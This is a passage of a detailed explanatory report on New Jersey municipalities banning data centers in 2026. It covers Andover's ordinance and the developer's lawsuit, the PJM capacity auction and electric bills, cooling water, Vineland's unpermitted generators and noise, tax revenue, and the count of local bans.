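On May 9, two days after the meeting, Walsh and Gilchrist announced in a video that the township would move to ban data centers. "No project, no money is worth tearing a town at its seams," Walsh said. He repeated the point in interviews that week but did not withdraw his arguments for the data center. He also told News 12 that he and his family had been threatened over the dispute. Government Technology reported that relatives had received death threats.

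In August he admitted to Hayes that he had been "naive" about how residents would react. That is probably accurate. Hundreds of people had already objected in April, but the committee went ahead with the height increase and then prepared another ordinance for May 7.

Members of the Sussex Visibility Brigade took credit for the reversal. "We dragged them to this decision," they wrote on Facebook, and planned a potluck to celebrate. They also guessed, without giving details, that an "impending lawsuit" had influenced the committee. They criticized Walsh and Gilchrist for not admitting mistakes or promising to be more open, and urged residents to come to the next meeting to make sure the committee kept its word.

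The evidence that protesters influenced the decision is stronger in Andover than in Millville, where the mayor had lawyers drafting a ban before the best-known campaign became visible. Andover's committee introduced standards for data centers on a Thursday, and its mayor promised to prohibit them that Saturday. No other known event in those two days could explain the change. The force used at the door may have mattered as much as the arguments about water and power, because the videos brought the township attention it plainly did not want.

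### Sixteen days to adopt Ordinance 2026-13

At a special meeting on Tuesday, May 12, the committee introduced Ordinance 2026-13 to repeal the zoning changes that allowed data centers and to prohibit data centers in every zone. The agenda had listed the repeal and the ban as separate ordinances, but the committee combined them.

Some later accounts say the ban took effect that evening. In *AI Data Center Sparks Sussex Collision*, InsiderNJ wrote that the committee rescinded its May 7 ordinance five days later and that data centers "were now banned". On May 12 the committee introduced the ban but did not adopt it. It had also only introduced the standards on May 7, so there was no adopted ordinance to rescind.

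The committee planned to hold the final vote on May 28. Fred Semrau, the township attorney, said at the special meeting that this left the Land Use Board only 16 days to decide whether the ordinance was consistent with the master plan, a review that usually takes 30 to 45 days. The 2025 ordinance allowing data centers took 42 days from introduction to adoption, and the 2024 ordinance creating the zone took about two months.

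Patricia Bussow, the township's administrator and clerk, explained the timetable in Township Journal's *Andover, Hardyston move toward banning data centers* (2026). If the board found the ban consistent with the master plan, the committee could adopt it on May 28. If not, the committee could override the board, but only after the board's 35-day review period expired, which made June 18 the next suitable meeting.

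On May 19, the board found the ban consistent. Township Journal (2026) reported that the committee adopted it unanimously on May 28. The vote was 5 to 0 if all five members attended.

The committee had no obvious need to hurry. A developer could have filed an application before the ban passed, which was a real risk for the township, but waiting until June 18 would have extended that risk by only three weeks. By not waiting, the committee gave National Land Developers an argument about procedure.

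### National Land Developers' lawsuit

The company filed its complaint in Sussex County Superior Court on July 10, 43 days after the vote and within the usual 45-day limit. According to WRNJ Radio's *Developer files lawsuit challenging Andover Township data center ordinance* (2026), the company wants a judge to declare the ban invalid, stop the township from enforcing it, and award attorney's fees and costs. Unlike Hexa, the company is not reported to have put a dollar figure on the lost project. Andover therefore seems to risk losing its ban and having to pay legal bills, but not a ruinous judgment.

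Scarinci Hollenbeck describes the events in the complaint as "nearly identical" to those in Monroe, because both townships worked on standards for data centers and then prohibited them. The events are similar, but Hexa has a stronger case because it owned its land, had approval for its warehouses and filed a data center application before the ban. National Land Developers filed no application, so it has no claim to a review under the old zoning.

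#### The planning purpose

The complaint alleges that "no valid land use purpose existed" for the ban and that adopting it "does not constitute sound planning". Walsh made this easier to argue when he explained the reversal by telling Hayes that "all the money in the world isn't worth the divisiveness". Avoiding division among residents is a good political reason, but the Municipal Land Use Law does not list it among the purposes of zoning.

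But a judge will consider more than the mayor's interviews. The ban is presumed valid, as Monroe's is, and residents had given the committee ordinary planning reasons for it. The opponents' letter, for example, cited diesel generators, noise, traffic and the area's rural character. A township may reasonably decide that a rural area is the wrong place for a data center. The company will probably lose on this point unless it can show that the committee considered only the anger.

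#### The review of the master plan

The company calls the Land Use Board's May 19 review "perfunctory and meritless". It says the board's finding contradicted its earlier actions on Ordinance 2025-15, which allowed data centers, and on two ordinances from 2026. It also complains that the township did not change its master plan before adopting the ban.

The ban may have brought the 2024 zone closer to the master plan. In April 2023 the board recommended making the Route 206 Redevelopment Plan part of the master plan. The committee modeled the zone on the redevelopment plan, and data centers were not on its list of permitted uses until an ordinance added them in September 2025. That ordinance records no new change to the master plan. In any case, a master plan is usually general enough for a board to find that a township could either allow or prohibit a particular use.

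#### The missing report and the notice

The procedural claims look more dangerous for the township. National Land Developers alleges that the board never prepared the required report on the ban or sent it to the committee.

If that is true, the committee's speed is a legal problem. A seven-day review is legal because 35 days is a maximum, but a committee without a report must wait the full 35 days, and this one voted after 16 days. The township might answer that the committee knew the board's conclusion, so the missing document made no difference to anyone. Semrau's remark, quoted in the company's complaint, at least shows that the township understood how tight the schedule was.

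The company also alleges that the township failed to give the required notice, which may raise the same question as in Monroe about individual notice to nearby owners.

As in Monroe, a procedural victory might not last, because the committee could readopt the ban within about two months. National Land Developers would have to file a complete application in that time, which would require the landowner's cooperation.

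#### The township's motion to dismiss

In July the mayor and committee said they had "no interest in settling" and would defend the ban vigorously. Walsh told Hayes the case was "cut and dry" and could take six months or a year. He wrote on social media that the township had the money in place to defend it.

By late summer the township had asked the judge to dismiss the case without considering the planning arguments. InsiderNJ's *A Rocky Date with Data in Andover* reports two grounds for the request. The township says that National Land Developers lacks standing, or a sufficient stake in the dispute, because it does not own the site and alleges "only a bare interest in developing the property". The company apparently had an agreement to buy the land, but the township says that interest "evaporated" before the company sued.

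In New Jersey, a plaintiff can challenge the zoning of land it does not own. The Municipal Land Use Law protects people whose right to acquire property is affected, as well as owners, and the state's courts grant standing fairly readily. A company with a current contract to buy the airport site would very likely have standing. A company whose contract had ended, and whose former seller had other plans, would struggle to explain what it could gain by winning.

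The company's best reply may depend on why the contract ended. If the buyer or seller withdrew because of the ban, the company could argue that the township destroyed the company's interest in the land and should not benefit from doing so. If the contract ended before the ban or for another reason, the township's argument is very strong.

The township's other ground is that the company never served, or formally delivered, the complaint. The municipal clerk swore to this in an affidavit. Township officials acknowledged receiving notice of the case in July and expected to respond within 30 days, but knowing about a lawsuit is not the same as being properly served.

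Judges usually give a plaintiff a chance to fix this kind of mistake. It is more serious here because, if the judge dismissed the case and told the company to start again, the company would be well past the 45-day limit for challenging the ban and would need the court's permission to sue late.

The court scheduled a hearing on the motion for October 7. As of early December, no result of that hearing or other ruling in the case was publicly known. Officials have said the ban stays in effect while the lawsuit continues.

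### The owner's plan for a warehouse

The township supported its motion with two letters from the landowner's lawyer. InsiderNJ names the landowner as BHT Properties of Florida. Bussow had earlier named the owner as "Series 2, P.S. (BBIS Investment)", also of Florida. These are probably the same owner or related companies. The lawyer wrote that the owner had nothing to do with the lawsuit, had no plans for a data center and "presently intends to proceed with the warehouse project" that the Land Use Board had approved.

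This helps the township a lot, because the owner would have been the most natural plaintiff, and its lawyer instead provided evidence against the company that sued. The owner had a practical reason to stay on good terms with the township, which will oversee construction of the warehouse. The word "presently" leaves the owner free to change its mind if a court strikes down the ban.

The letters are less welcome to residents. The ban prohibited data centers on the site but still allows warehouses, and the approval for 650,000 square feet of warehouse space and 130 loading bays predates the dispute. People who opposed a data center because of its power use, water use or constant noise may still prefer the warehouse, but neither building would keep the old airport rural, as other residents wanted.

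### The November election

Three of the committee's five seats were on the ballot on November 3, one of them for an unexpired term. Walsh was among the Republicans defending those seats. Challengers Cynthia Chase and Nicole Guerrieri ran as a team, Chase for a full term under the slogan "Our Town First" and Guerrieri as a Democrat for the unexpired term. They advertised a September fundraiser on the Facebook page "Stop Andover NJ Data Center", evidently expecting the issue to win them votes.

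Zoe Heath, who chairs the Sussex County Democratic Committee, accused local Republicans in a post of lobbying for data centers and threatening officials who resisted. Joseph LaBarbera, the county's Republican chair, denied that he or other party leaders had lobbied for them, called her post "possibly a deliberate lie" and asked for an apology. The published exchange contains no evidence for her accusation, but it does show that neither party wanted voters to think it supported data centers.

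Andover usually votes Republican. In the 2025 race for governor, the Republican candidate received 1,494 votes in the township and the Democrat, Mikie Sherrill, received 1,027, according to New Jersey Division of Elections' *Governor Sussex County* (2025). Local races can be closer. In Walsh's previous race, probably in 2023, he received 828 votes, his running mate Michael Lensak 697 and the only Democrat 586, according to the unofficial results in Township Journal's *Funds for Byram buildings rejected*. Lensak finished 111 votes ahead of the Democrat, which is fewer than the number of Andover residents Walsh estimated were at the May 7 meeting.

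Seewald (2026), in *Is western New Jersey turning purple?*, reports that Democrats made gains in Sussex County and that Rebecca Bennett, their successful candidate for Congress, carried it, although the county remained Republican at the county level. These results don't show who won the township race in Andover, where voters may have judged Walsh either for inviting the data center or for banning it. As of early December, public reports had not included the result of that race.

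The ban would probably survive whoever won the election, because the committee had adopted it unanimously and the challengers were campaigning among the people who had demanded it.

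## Electricity, water, noise and tax revenue: the evidence

Residents of Monroe, Millville and Andover opposed data centers for much the same reasons, saying they would raise electric bills, use up water and bring noise and exhaust. Supporters mainly cited tax revenue and jobs. The claim about electric bills has the best evidence, but a local ban can do very little about those bills. Noise and air pollution are better reasons for a town to ban data centers, largely because of what has happened in Vineland since the data center there began running.

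### The rise in electric bills

Average electric bills in New Jersey rose by about 17% to 20% in 2025, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the New Jersey Board of Public Utilities. Most of the increase came on June 1. *AI Data Centers Blamed for New Jersey Electric Bill Surge* (106.3 The Bear, 2026) puts the cost at about $260 per household for the year. In August 2026, Hayes reported that New Jersey residents had paid about 22% more so far that year than the year before, or nearly $400 a year per household. No other state had a larger increase, according to his figures, which came from MIT and the news site Heatmap.

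The increases for the two years probably overlap. In early 2026 customers were still paying the higher rates that began in June 2025, so a comparison with early 2025 counts that jump a second time. It would be wrong to add the percentages and conclude that bills rose by more than 40%.

Opponents of data centers usually cite *Fool's Gold* (2026), by the progressive think tank New Jersey Policy Perspective. It calls data centers "the main driver" of the June 2025 increase in electricity bills. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, replies that its members cover their fair share of energy costs. Judging between these claims requires knowing how the regional grid sets a price that every customer pays.

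### How the capacity auction works

PJM Interconnection runs the electric grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., including all of New Jersey. Besides the electricity that customers use, they pay for capacity, which is a promise by power plants to be available when demand is highest. The Jersey Vindicator (2026) compares it to an insurance policy. PJM buys capacity in an auction:

1. PJM forecasts the highest demand it expects in a future year, which runs from June 1 to May 31. Utilities report large new customers, and most planned data centers enter the forecast this way. PJM normally does this three years ahead, but its December 2025 auction was for a year that began only 18 months later.
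2. It adds a reserve, recently about 20%, so that the grid should run short of power only about once in ten years.
3. It sets a sliding scale of prices. If it can buy 106% of the capacity it needs, the price is zero. At 101.5% the price is half the maximum, and at 99% or less it is the maximum.
4. Power plant owners and other suppliers offer capacity at prices they choose, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until they meet the scale.
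5. Every supplier that PJM accepts receives the same price, in dollars per megawatt per day. Areas with too few transmission lines may pay more.
6. The companies that sell electricity to homes and businesses pay for the capacity and recover the cost through bills.

The scale makes the price so sensitive to demand that a shift of seven percentage points can take the price from zero to the maximum. Lahvis and colleagues report that in the auction for 2026–27, large new customers increased the capacity PJM bought by 0.7% and the total cost by 82.1%.

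A house that draws 3 kilowatts when the grid is busiest needs 0.003 megawatts of capacity. At New Jersey's 2024–25 price of $53.31 per megawatt-day, that capacity cost about $58 a year. At the 2025–26 price of $269.92, it cost about $296, or roughly $20 more a month. This illustrative figure is close to the increase households saw in the summer of 2025.

### How much of the increase came from data centers

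The best estimates come from Monitoring Analytics, the independent market monitor for PJM's grid. It recalculates each auction without the large new customers, which are mostly data centers, and compares the resulting total cost with the actual cost.

| Year beginning June 1 | Price per megawatt-day, most of the grid | Share of total cost due to data centers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | No estimate |
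| 2025 | $269.92 | 64% |
| 2026 | $329.17 | 45% |
| 2027 | $333.44 | 40% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | 38% |

The monitor attributes $29.4 billion (46%) of the $63.6 billion total over the four auctions to data centers. The prices come from Lahvis and colleagues, and the shares for 2025 and 2026 follow from the monitor's percentages in their study. Utility Dive reported the shares for 2027 and 2028.

PJM has capped the price since the auction for 2026–27, which limits how far any new demand can raise it, so the falling share does not mean that data centers matter less. Without the cap, the total cost for 2027–28 would have been much higher, and data centers would have accounted for about 74% of it.

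A rough estimate from these figures is that the large new customers caused about 70% of the June 2025 increase. The price rose from $28.92 to $269.92, and without those customers it would have been about $100. The estimate is less exact for New Jersey, where the price started higher.

New Jersey Policy Perspective's *Why Are New Jersey's Electricity Bills Going Up* gives another 70% figure, for data centers' share of the projected growth in electricity demand. sjclimate.news misreported it as their share of the increase in bills, although that share also seems to be close to 70%.

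It is therefore fair to call data centers the "main driver," but they were not the only cause. New demand raises prices this much only when nobody can build power plants fast enough to meet it. New gas plants in PJM's region have taken an average of 7.4 years to go from application to grid connection agreement, and gas turbine manufacturers have long backlogs. The monitor's method also holds supply constant. If nobody had expected data centers, some old power plants might have closed, which would have raised prices somewhat anyway.

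The industry's reply is true only in the narrow sense that data centers pay the same capacity price as other customers, because their demand raises that price for everyone. Customers also start paying before the data centers exist. Of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion was for ones not yet built.

In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from these costs. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies could not keep that promise under PJM's current rules. He wants data centers to arrange their own power supply or buy capacity in a separate auction. New Jersey has since passed a law on who pays for the grid costs of large facilities, but a state cannot change the rules of PJM's auction.

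### Whether a town's ban can lower its bills

The 1.4-gigawatt campus that A1 Data Center promoted in Millville would have used about 12.3 terawatt-hours of electricity a year if it ran constantly at full power. That is about a sixth of what all of New Jersey uses, which is roughly 70 to 75 terawatt-hours a year.

*AI Data Centers Drive 20% Electric Bill Spike* (New Jersey Policy Perspective, 2026) projects that New Jersey's data centers together will use nearly 10% of the state's electricity by 2030. The Millville campus alone would have used more than that, even at 80% of full power.

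Millville's ban almost certainly did not change its residents' electricity bills. PJM now treats a large project as firm demand only if the developer has made a financial commitment and has also committed to construction, electric service or a long-term power supply. It may leave other projects out of its capacity auction forecast, and A1 had announced no commitments. A project left out of the forecast does not affect the capacity price, so banning it cannot lower bills.

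Even a firm 1.4-gigawatt project would not have changed the price in the latest auctions. Utility Dive reported that the 2027–28 auction fell about 6.5 gigawatts short of PJM's target. With 1.4 gigawatts less demand, the shortage would still have been large and the price would have stayed at the cap. Removing that demand would have made the grid a little more reliable, but it would not have lowered residents' bills.

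A developer can also move to another town or state. Data centers in Virginia or Ohio compete for the same capacity, and WPG Talk Radio points out that they raise rates for all of PJM's 67 million customers, including those in New Jersey.

A data center's location used to matter more. Transmission lines could not bring enough power into New Jersey at the busiest times, so capacity prices there were often higher than in the rest of the region. A data center in New Jersey could then raise prices in the state without raising them in Ohio. Since the auction for 2025–26, the shortage has covered the whole grid and prices have converged. If local shortages return, keeping large data centers out of the state could help its residents, but many towns would have to ban them to make a difference.

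A ban can protect residents from some local costs, such as new substations and power lines, if the utility would otherwise charge all its customers for them. Mayor Dan Dixon of Millville warned that one site could raise everyone's bills, but that is a regional problem that a city of Millville's size cannot solve.

### How data centers use water

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. With evaporative cooling, pumps send warm water through a cooling tower, where part of it evaporates and carries heat away. The operator has to replace the evaporated water continuously. Evaporating one gallon removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat.

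A closed-loop system circulates the same water through sealed pipes between the servers and outdoor equipment. If fans and chillers then release the heat into the air, as in a home air conditioner, very little water escapes, but the fans and chillers use more electricity and can be loud. Some closed-loop systems still consume water because they pass their heat to a second system that cools by evaporation. Monroe's withdrawn draft would have allowed this.

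ANJEC warns that closed cooling loops can lose 25% of their water each month, though that loss is small compared with the water used in evaporative cooling. If a loop held a million gallons, the operator would have to add about 3 million gallons a year, while a 300-megawatt data center that relied entirely on evaporation would use about a billion gallons.

#### The figures for Monroe and Millville

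The estimate of 20 million gallons of water a year that has come up in connection with Monroe is probably for the data center in Vineland. Government Technology's *New Jersey Neighbors Sue Over Humming Noise From Data Center* gives that figure as the Vineland data center's projected use at full operation. About 180 households use that much, at 300 gallons a day each. It is about 2% of what the building would need with full evaporative cooling, so the projection makes sense only if DataOne, the company building it, cools it mostly without evaporation. No comparable estimate is known for Hexa's data center in Monroe.

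Carmona's unsourced figure for Millville, billions of gallons a year, may have come from national estimates. ANJEC cites one from Food & Water Watch of up to 720 billion gallons a year by 2028 for all U.S. data centers. But "billions" is also physically plausible for Millville, since a 1.4-gigawatt campus that removed all its heat by evaporation would use almost 5 billion gallons a year. With a sealed system it might use a small fraction of that, and A1 never explained its cooling in enough detail to tell how much water the campus would use.

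By the same calculation, the model ordinance's figure of 3 to 5 million gallons of water a day is about right for a 300-to-500-megawatt data center that uses evaporative cooling. The figure is far too high for a data center that does not use evaporative cooling.

The opponents' numbers for water use are reasonable if a data center uses evaporative cooling, and so are the supporters' assurances if it doesn't. A town that cared only about water could prohibit evaporative cooling, limit the gallons an operator may take and require a meter that the public can check. In Monroe, where residents were worried about the Kirkwood-Cohansey aquifer, these rules would have answered most of that concern but probably made the noise worse.

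### Noise and exhaust in Vineland

Opponents in all three towns could point to Vineland, where a very large data center is already running. DataOne, a French company, owns the site and is building the facility. Sierra Club (2026) reports that the landowner's company, Northeast Precast, is a minority shareholder. Nebius, a Dutch company, operates the computers and will supply computing power to Microsoft under a $17 billion contract. The $17 billion is the value of that contract, not the cost of the building, although some reports call this a $17 billion project.

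The planning board approved the first phase in June 2024 with little public comment. The usual figures for the finished campus are 2.6 million square feet and 300 megawatts, though The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave 2.4 million square feet in January. *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility* (Hayes, 2026) puts the campus's maximum demand at 350 megawatts, more than double what the rest of the city uses.

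DataOne's chief executive, Charles-Antoine Beyney, told residents the project would avoid the problems of older data centers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said on-site generators would provide 85% of its power and the cooling system would recycle its water. Company officials said any noise came from construction and did not violate local rules.

#### The unpermitted generators

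DataOne first applied for an air permit for more than 30 gas engines of a type common on cruise ships. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection found several deficiencies in the application, and the company withdrew it in May 2026. It decided instead to use fuel cells, which turn natural gas into electricity without burning it.

In August, Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* revealed that the site was using gas generators for power in the meantime. A drone's thermal camera showed at least 45 running, each the size of a tractor-trailer. The site had 62 generators, none with a permit. Marcellus Drilling News' *NJ Hits Vineland Data Center with $1.07M Fine Over 62 Gas Generators* (2026) puts their combined capacity at nearly 123 megawatts, or about 2 megawatts each. New Jersey requires a permit for any generator of 37 kilowatts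 or more, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center fined $1M for operating natural gas generators without permit* (2026).

State officials said they saw the generators during an inspection on July 29, 2026, but not during one in December 2025. This is hard to understand because DataOne wrote, in a letter that Simon (2026) obtained for *REVEALED*, that generators began arriving in July 2025 and that 16 were running by October. The company started another 16 in early February and had all 62 running by June. By the July 2026 inspection, they had run for more than 46,000 hours in total.

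Xiaomeng Jin, an air pollution researcher at Rutgers University, estimated for Simon that the generators had emitted about 140 tons of nitrogen oxides, gases that form smog and can worsen asthma. That would put the site among the state's five largest sources in 2025. She and Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, both calculated that the generators could emit more than 1,500 tons a year if they all ran constantly, compared with the state's 25-ton threshold for a "major source."

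The two emissions figures are consistent, since the generators ran for about 8% of the hours in a year and emitted about 9% of what they would have emitted running constantly. The lower figure is the better guide to what neighbors have breathed so far. The higher figure matters because permit rules depend on what equipment could emit, and the company skipped the review those rules require.

On September 22 the state fined DataOne $1.07 million, its largest penalty ever against a data center. It gave the company 45 days to obtain permits or shut down the generators, which could keep running in the meantime, according to Simon (2026), in *New Jersey says DataOne's 62 generators are illegal*. DataOne disputed that the temporary generators needed permits but said it would apply for them. The deadline passed in early November, and as of early December no public report showed whether the company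 had met it.

Matt Williams of Sustain SJ said a fine of that size does not affect a company like DataOne. He is probably right, because a million dollars is small next to a $17 billion contract, and the generators let the company start computing months before its permanent power supply was ready.

#### The complaints and measurements

Andrew and Stevi Groetsch, who live less than a mile from the site, told Floodlight that the noise wakes them at night and that they have complained since November 2025. Tiffany Leone-Vespa, who lives about a mile away, compared it to an airplane behind her house. *"You sold us out!" Vineland residents keep fighting anyway* (Johnson, 2026) describes a hum that shakes a child's windows at a similar distance. The county health department received more than 100 noise complaints between March and September.

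County officials have measured the noise at least once. They inspected the site on March 10 and issued a notice of violation for noise above 50 decibels between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., according to a class-action complaint by two neighbors, Scott Montgomery and Michael Gentile. The neighbors count 1,013 households within a mile. Government Technology reports that they sued in federal court, while Floodlight reports that they sued in state court. No report gives the actual reading, so it is unclear how far the noise exceeded 50 decibels.

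The timing suggests that the noise comes mainly from the generators. The first group started in October, and the Groetsches began complaining in November. The second started in February, and complaints to the county increased in March. Construction is an unlikely source of a hum at three in the morning. If the generators are the main source, the fuel cells could make the site much quieter, and DataOne would be partly right that the problem is temporary. But the cooling fans will remain, and the number of servers is still growing.

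ANJEC says noise from data centers often exceeds 80 to 90 decibels. Those levels apply near the equipment. Sound from a single machine drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so 90 decibels at 33 feet would be about 52 at half a mile. Many machines together are louder, and walls and trees reduce the sound, but noise at a house half a mile away could plausibly be near the nighttime limit.

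Local noise rules are also hard to enforce because ordinary meters measure low-frequency hums poorly, Kyle Hart of the National Parks Conservation Association told EESI, a nonprofit that studies energy policy. Neighbors of data centers have reported lost sleep, headaches, nausea and high blood pressure. Linn Valley's *Noise & Infrasound*, a local government guide, cautions that little research connects data center noise to particular illnesses. It recommends measuring noise indoors and at night, and analyzing separate frequencies. Even without proof of illness, lost sleep is reason enough for a town to act.

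#### Fuel cells and the second phase

In August the Vineland Planning Board voted 8 to 1 to approve the fuel cells and a liquefied natural gas tank. A couple of hundred people attended the six-hour hearing, and nobody spoke in favor during the public comments, according to WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan* (2026). John Casadia, who voted no, wanted a thorough investigation of the environmental effects. The other members said the zoning permitted the plan without a variance. That same month the city issued two stop-work orders, one because DataOne had moved fuel cells onto the site without permission.

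The fuel cells should emit far less of the pollution that causes smog, but they will do little to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A representative of Bloom Energy, the manufacturer, testified that they could emit more than 2 billion pounds of carbon dioxide a year. At 300 megawatts, that is about 760 pounds per megawatt-hour, roughly the same as an efficient gas power plant.

A council that considers allowing a data center cannot know whether the operator will follow the rules. Supporters have some grounds to say that Vineland shows what happens when a company breaks them, and that a law-abiding operator would be a better neighbor. Monroe's withdrawn draft had the same nighttime noise limit as Vineland, 50 decibels. The county cited DataOne for exceeding that limit in March, and people were still complaining in September. The state took about nine months to notice generators that had started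 running in October. A small township with a part-time zoning officer would probably not have enforced the rules any better.

### Tax revenue and jobs

Linda Karlovitch, the mayor of Kenilworth in Union County, has made the best case of any New Jersey official for a data center. The drug company Merck was one of the borough's largest taxpayers until it sold its 108-acre campus there in 2023. CoreWeave, an AI cloud-computing company, later bought the vacant campus for $322 million and plans a data center of about 400,000 square feet. According to WOBM, Karlovitch said Merck's departure could have had "a devastating financial impact on our taxpayers" and that rezoning turned it into "a substantial financial opportunity".

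She also answered the other objections. The campus has its own substation, which has run for decades. She said the closed-loop cooling system would use no water. CoreWeave will put barrier walls around quieter cooling equipment. Residents have packed council meetings anyway, and many doubt that the effects will stay on the site.

Kenilworth is a much better place for a data center than Monroe's farmland. The buildings, roads and substation are already there, and an empty campus costs a small borough a lot of money. The mayor's claim about water is close to true if the system releases its heat through air-cooled chillers, as her comparison with home air conditioning suggests. Her reassurance about the grid is weaker, because the existing substation avoids some local construction but CoreWeave still adds to the demand in PJM's auction.

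WOBM doesn't report how much CoreWeave will pay in taxes. If the borough assessed the campus at its purchase price and the combined tax rate were 2.5%, which is a guess, the bill would be about $8 million a year, split among the borough, the schools and the county.

People who expect more tax revenue than this may be thinking of Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centers pay for a large part of the budget. Much of that money comes from a tax on computer equipment. New Jersey towns tax land and buildings but, with few exceptions, cannot tax a business's equipment. Most of an AI data center's value is in its servers, so the same data center would bring a New Jersey town far less. This may be one reason Andover officials discussed a payment in lieu of taxes, which they could negotiate.

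#### Permanent and temporary jobs

DataOne and Nebius expect to create about 200 permanent jobs in Vineland and pay millions of dollars in taxes, according to the Pinelands Alliance. Beyney also promised a vertical farm that would give produce to residents in need. No figures for actual hiring or tax payments are public yet.

Two hundred jobs in 2.6 million square feet is one job per 13,000 square feet. At that rate, Hexa's data center in Monroe would have employed about 85 people, more than the 20 that Councilman John Valentine expected. A warehouse of the same size would probably employ several hundred, at lower pay and with far more trucks. Millville's finding that data centers offer few jobs for the land they use is therefore accurate, though a town that wants tax revenue without traffic might consider a small workforce an advantage.

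Building trades unions around the country have supported data centers because building a large one can employ hundreds of electricians, pipefitters and other workers for several years. The work ends when the building is finished, but union members move from project to project, so a steady supply of large projects matters more to them than the permanent jobs at any one site. They lose little work when one town bans data centers if the developer builds nearby, but they could lose a lot from more than a hundred bans.

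The unions' interest depends on who gets the work. The Sierra Club describes Northeast Precast, DataOne's local partner, as non-union. When Governor Mikie Sherrill announced the fine against DataOne, she said data centers would have to "create good-paying union jobs" and invest in communities, according to *New Jersey Fines Vineland Data Center $1.07 Million for Air Pollution Violations* (2026).

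Business groups have also backed the Vineland project. The New Jersey Business & Industry Association testified that the state should support AI projects that supply their own power, create jobs and protect the environment, McKillop reports. The developer says that because the site will use fuel cells, it won't raise other customers' bills. This is mostly right for electricity if the fuel cells supply nearly all the power, but it is less certain for natural gas, because the site will be a large new buyer.

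New Jersey Policy Perspective takes the opposite view in *Fool's Gold*, arguing that data centers bring few lasting benefits and cost states money through subsidies. It wants New Jersey to restrict or end those subsidies. That is a sound criticism of the state's tax incentives, but it has little bearing on a town's budget, because the state pays for state tax credits and the town collects the property tax.

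For a single town, the financial argument favors a data center. Andover has roughly 2,300 households. If each pays $400 more a year for electricity, together they pay about $900,000 more, whether the next data center is built on Stickles Pond Road or in Ohio. The offer that Mayor Tom Walsh described was worth up to $5 million a year. Even half that amount would have exceeded the added electricity costs.

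But the people living closest would have had to put up with the noise and exhaust while sharing the money with the whole township. A family kept awake at night is unlikely to consider a few hundred dollars off its tax bill enough compensation.

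## The spread of local bans and the state's response

By late October 2026, about a fifth of New Jersey's 564 municipalities had banned or restricted data centers, and many of them had never received a proposal for one. Governor Mikie Sherrill regulated the industry at the state level and resisted calls for a statewide moratorium, but she did not try to stop the local bans.

### How many towns have bans

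The published counts are confusing because they measure different things. On August 25, CRAN announced that Jackson had become the 38th town in the state to ban data centers, according to Insider NJ's *Jackson Becomes 38th New Jersey Town to Ban Data Centers*. Eight days later, *Nearly 100 NJ towns have banned data centers* (Hayes, 2026) put the number at 93.

CRAN's earlier numbers seem to have covered mostly the bans it had worked on; towns did not pass 55 bans in a week. Ben Dziobek, its director, told Hayes that his coalition had helped with nearly 40 and that he had found the rest through "deep research". By then news outlets had repeated the lower numbers as statewide totals. 6sqft's *Jersey City bans data centers on industrial land* (2026) called Jersey City the 34th municipality with a ban when its council voted on August 19, but the true number was probably much higher.

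| Date in 2026 | Count | Who counted | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | About 24 | NJ Spotlight News | Bans since February |
| August 5 | More than 25 | Hayes | Bans |
| August 19 | 34 | CRAN's sequence | Apparently bans that CRAN knew of or worked on |
| September 2 | 93 | CRAN | All the bans it could find |
| September 2 | 109 | ANJEC | Permanent and temporary bans |
| October 28 | 122 | ANJEC | Bans and site restrictions |

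ANJEC's September figure comes from Pinelands Alliance's *From Pinelands to Highlands* (2026), where its director counts towns that had acted "to permanently or temporarily ban data centers". In October ANJEC listed moratoriums separately, which probably explains much of the gap between 93 and 109. Six municipalities had passed or proposed a moratorium, and Mercer and Warren counties had each passed a one-year moratorium. The county moratoriums probably have little legal force over private projects, because municipalities hold the power to zone.

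Even the October total includes more than outright bans. ANJEC's list includes Hammonton, where zoning does not permit data centers. Many other towns could qualify on that basis. Jersey City's ordinance applies only to its industrial district and does not affect five data centers in downtown office buildings, according to Jersey City (2026).

On December 2, Hayes reported that more than 120 towns had banned data centers. He linked to ANJEC's list, so his figure is the October count, which includes restrictions as well as bans. Another 13 towns had introduced ordinances by October, so the December total may well be higher.

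### Why the bans spread

Dziobek describes a "feedback loop" in which one town passes a ban and a neighbor copies the exact ordinance. ANJEC's list gives this some support. In Gloucester County, which includes Monroe, 11 of the 24 municipalities have passed a ban or restriction, compared with 4 of 70 in Bergen County, in the suburbs of New York City.

But the densest known cluster of local ordinances is in Warren County, where Monroe, Millville and Andover had little influence. The county had sent out a model ordinance by January 2026, months before Monroe voted. County Commissioner James Kern told the Pinelands Alliance that 14 of the county's 22 municipalities had adopted an ordinance since receiving the model, and that three more had similar protections of their own.

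There is little direct evidence that other councils acted because of the three towns. Cherry Hill's mayor, David Fleisher, warned about "other towns" where a developer had applied first, and he may well have meant Monroe. A resident who urged Cherry Hill to act named a different project, a 17,000-square-foot data center that American Tower wants to build in East Greenwich, according to WHYY's *Fleisher: 'As long as I'm mayor'*. In Jackson, Councilman Chris Pollak said more than half of the township was pinelands or wetlands. Jersey City's mayor, James Solomon, wanted to keep scarce industrial land for employers.

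The three towns probably mattered more as publicity that campaigners could use. Videos from Andover reached hundreds of thousands of people, and press reports about later bans often mentioned all three towns. By early summer, CRAN had worked in most of the roughly 20 towns then known to have bans and was involved with 40 more, according to The New Jersey Democrat's *DATA CENTERS UNDER FIRE*. Insider NJ reported that North Brunswick, East Brunswick and Stafford all passed bans on the same night in August.

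Party made little difference to whether local officials supported bans. Howell's all-Republican council voted unanimously for one, Insider NJ reported, and Pollak, who introduced Jackson's ban, is a Republican. Asbury Park's Democratic mayor, Tom Moor, also supported a ban. The most outspoken critic of local bans has been the mayor of Mount Laurel, which has an all-Democratic council. Neptune and Montgomery, a township in Somerset County, each used a single ordinance to ban both data centers and immigrant detention centers.

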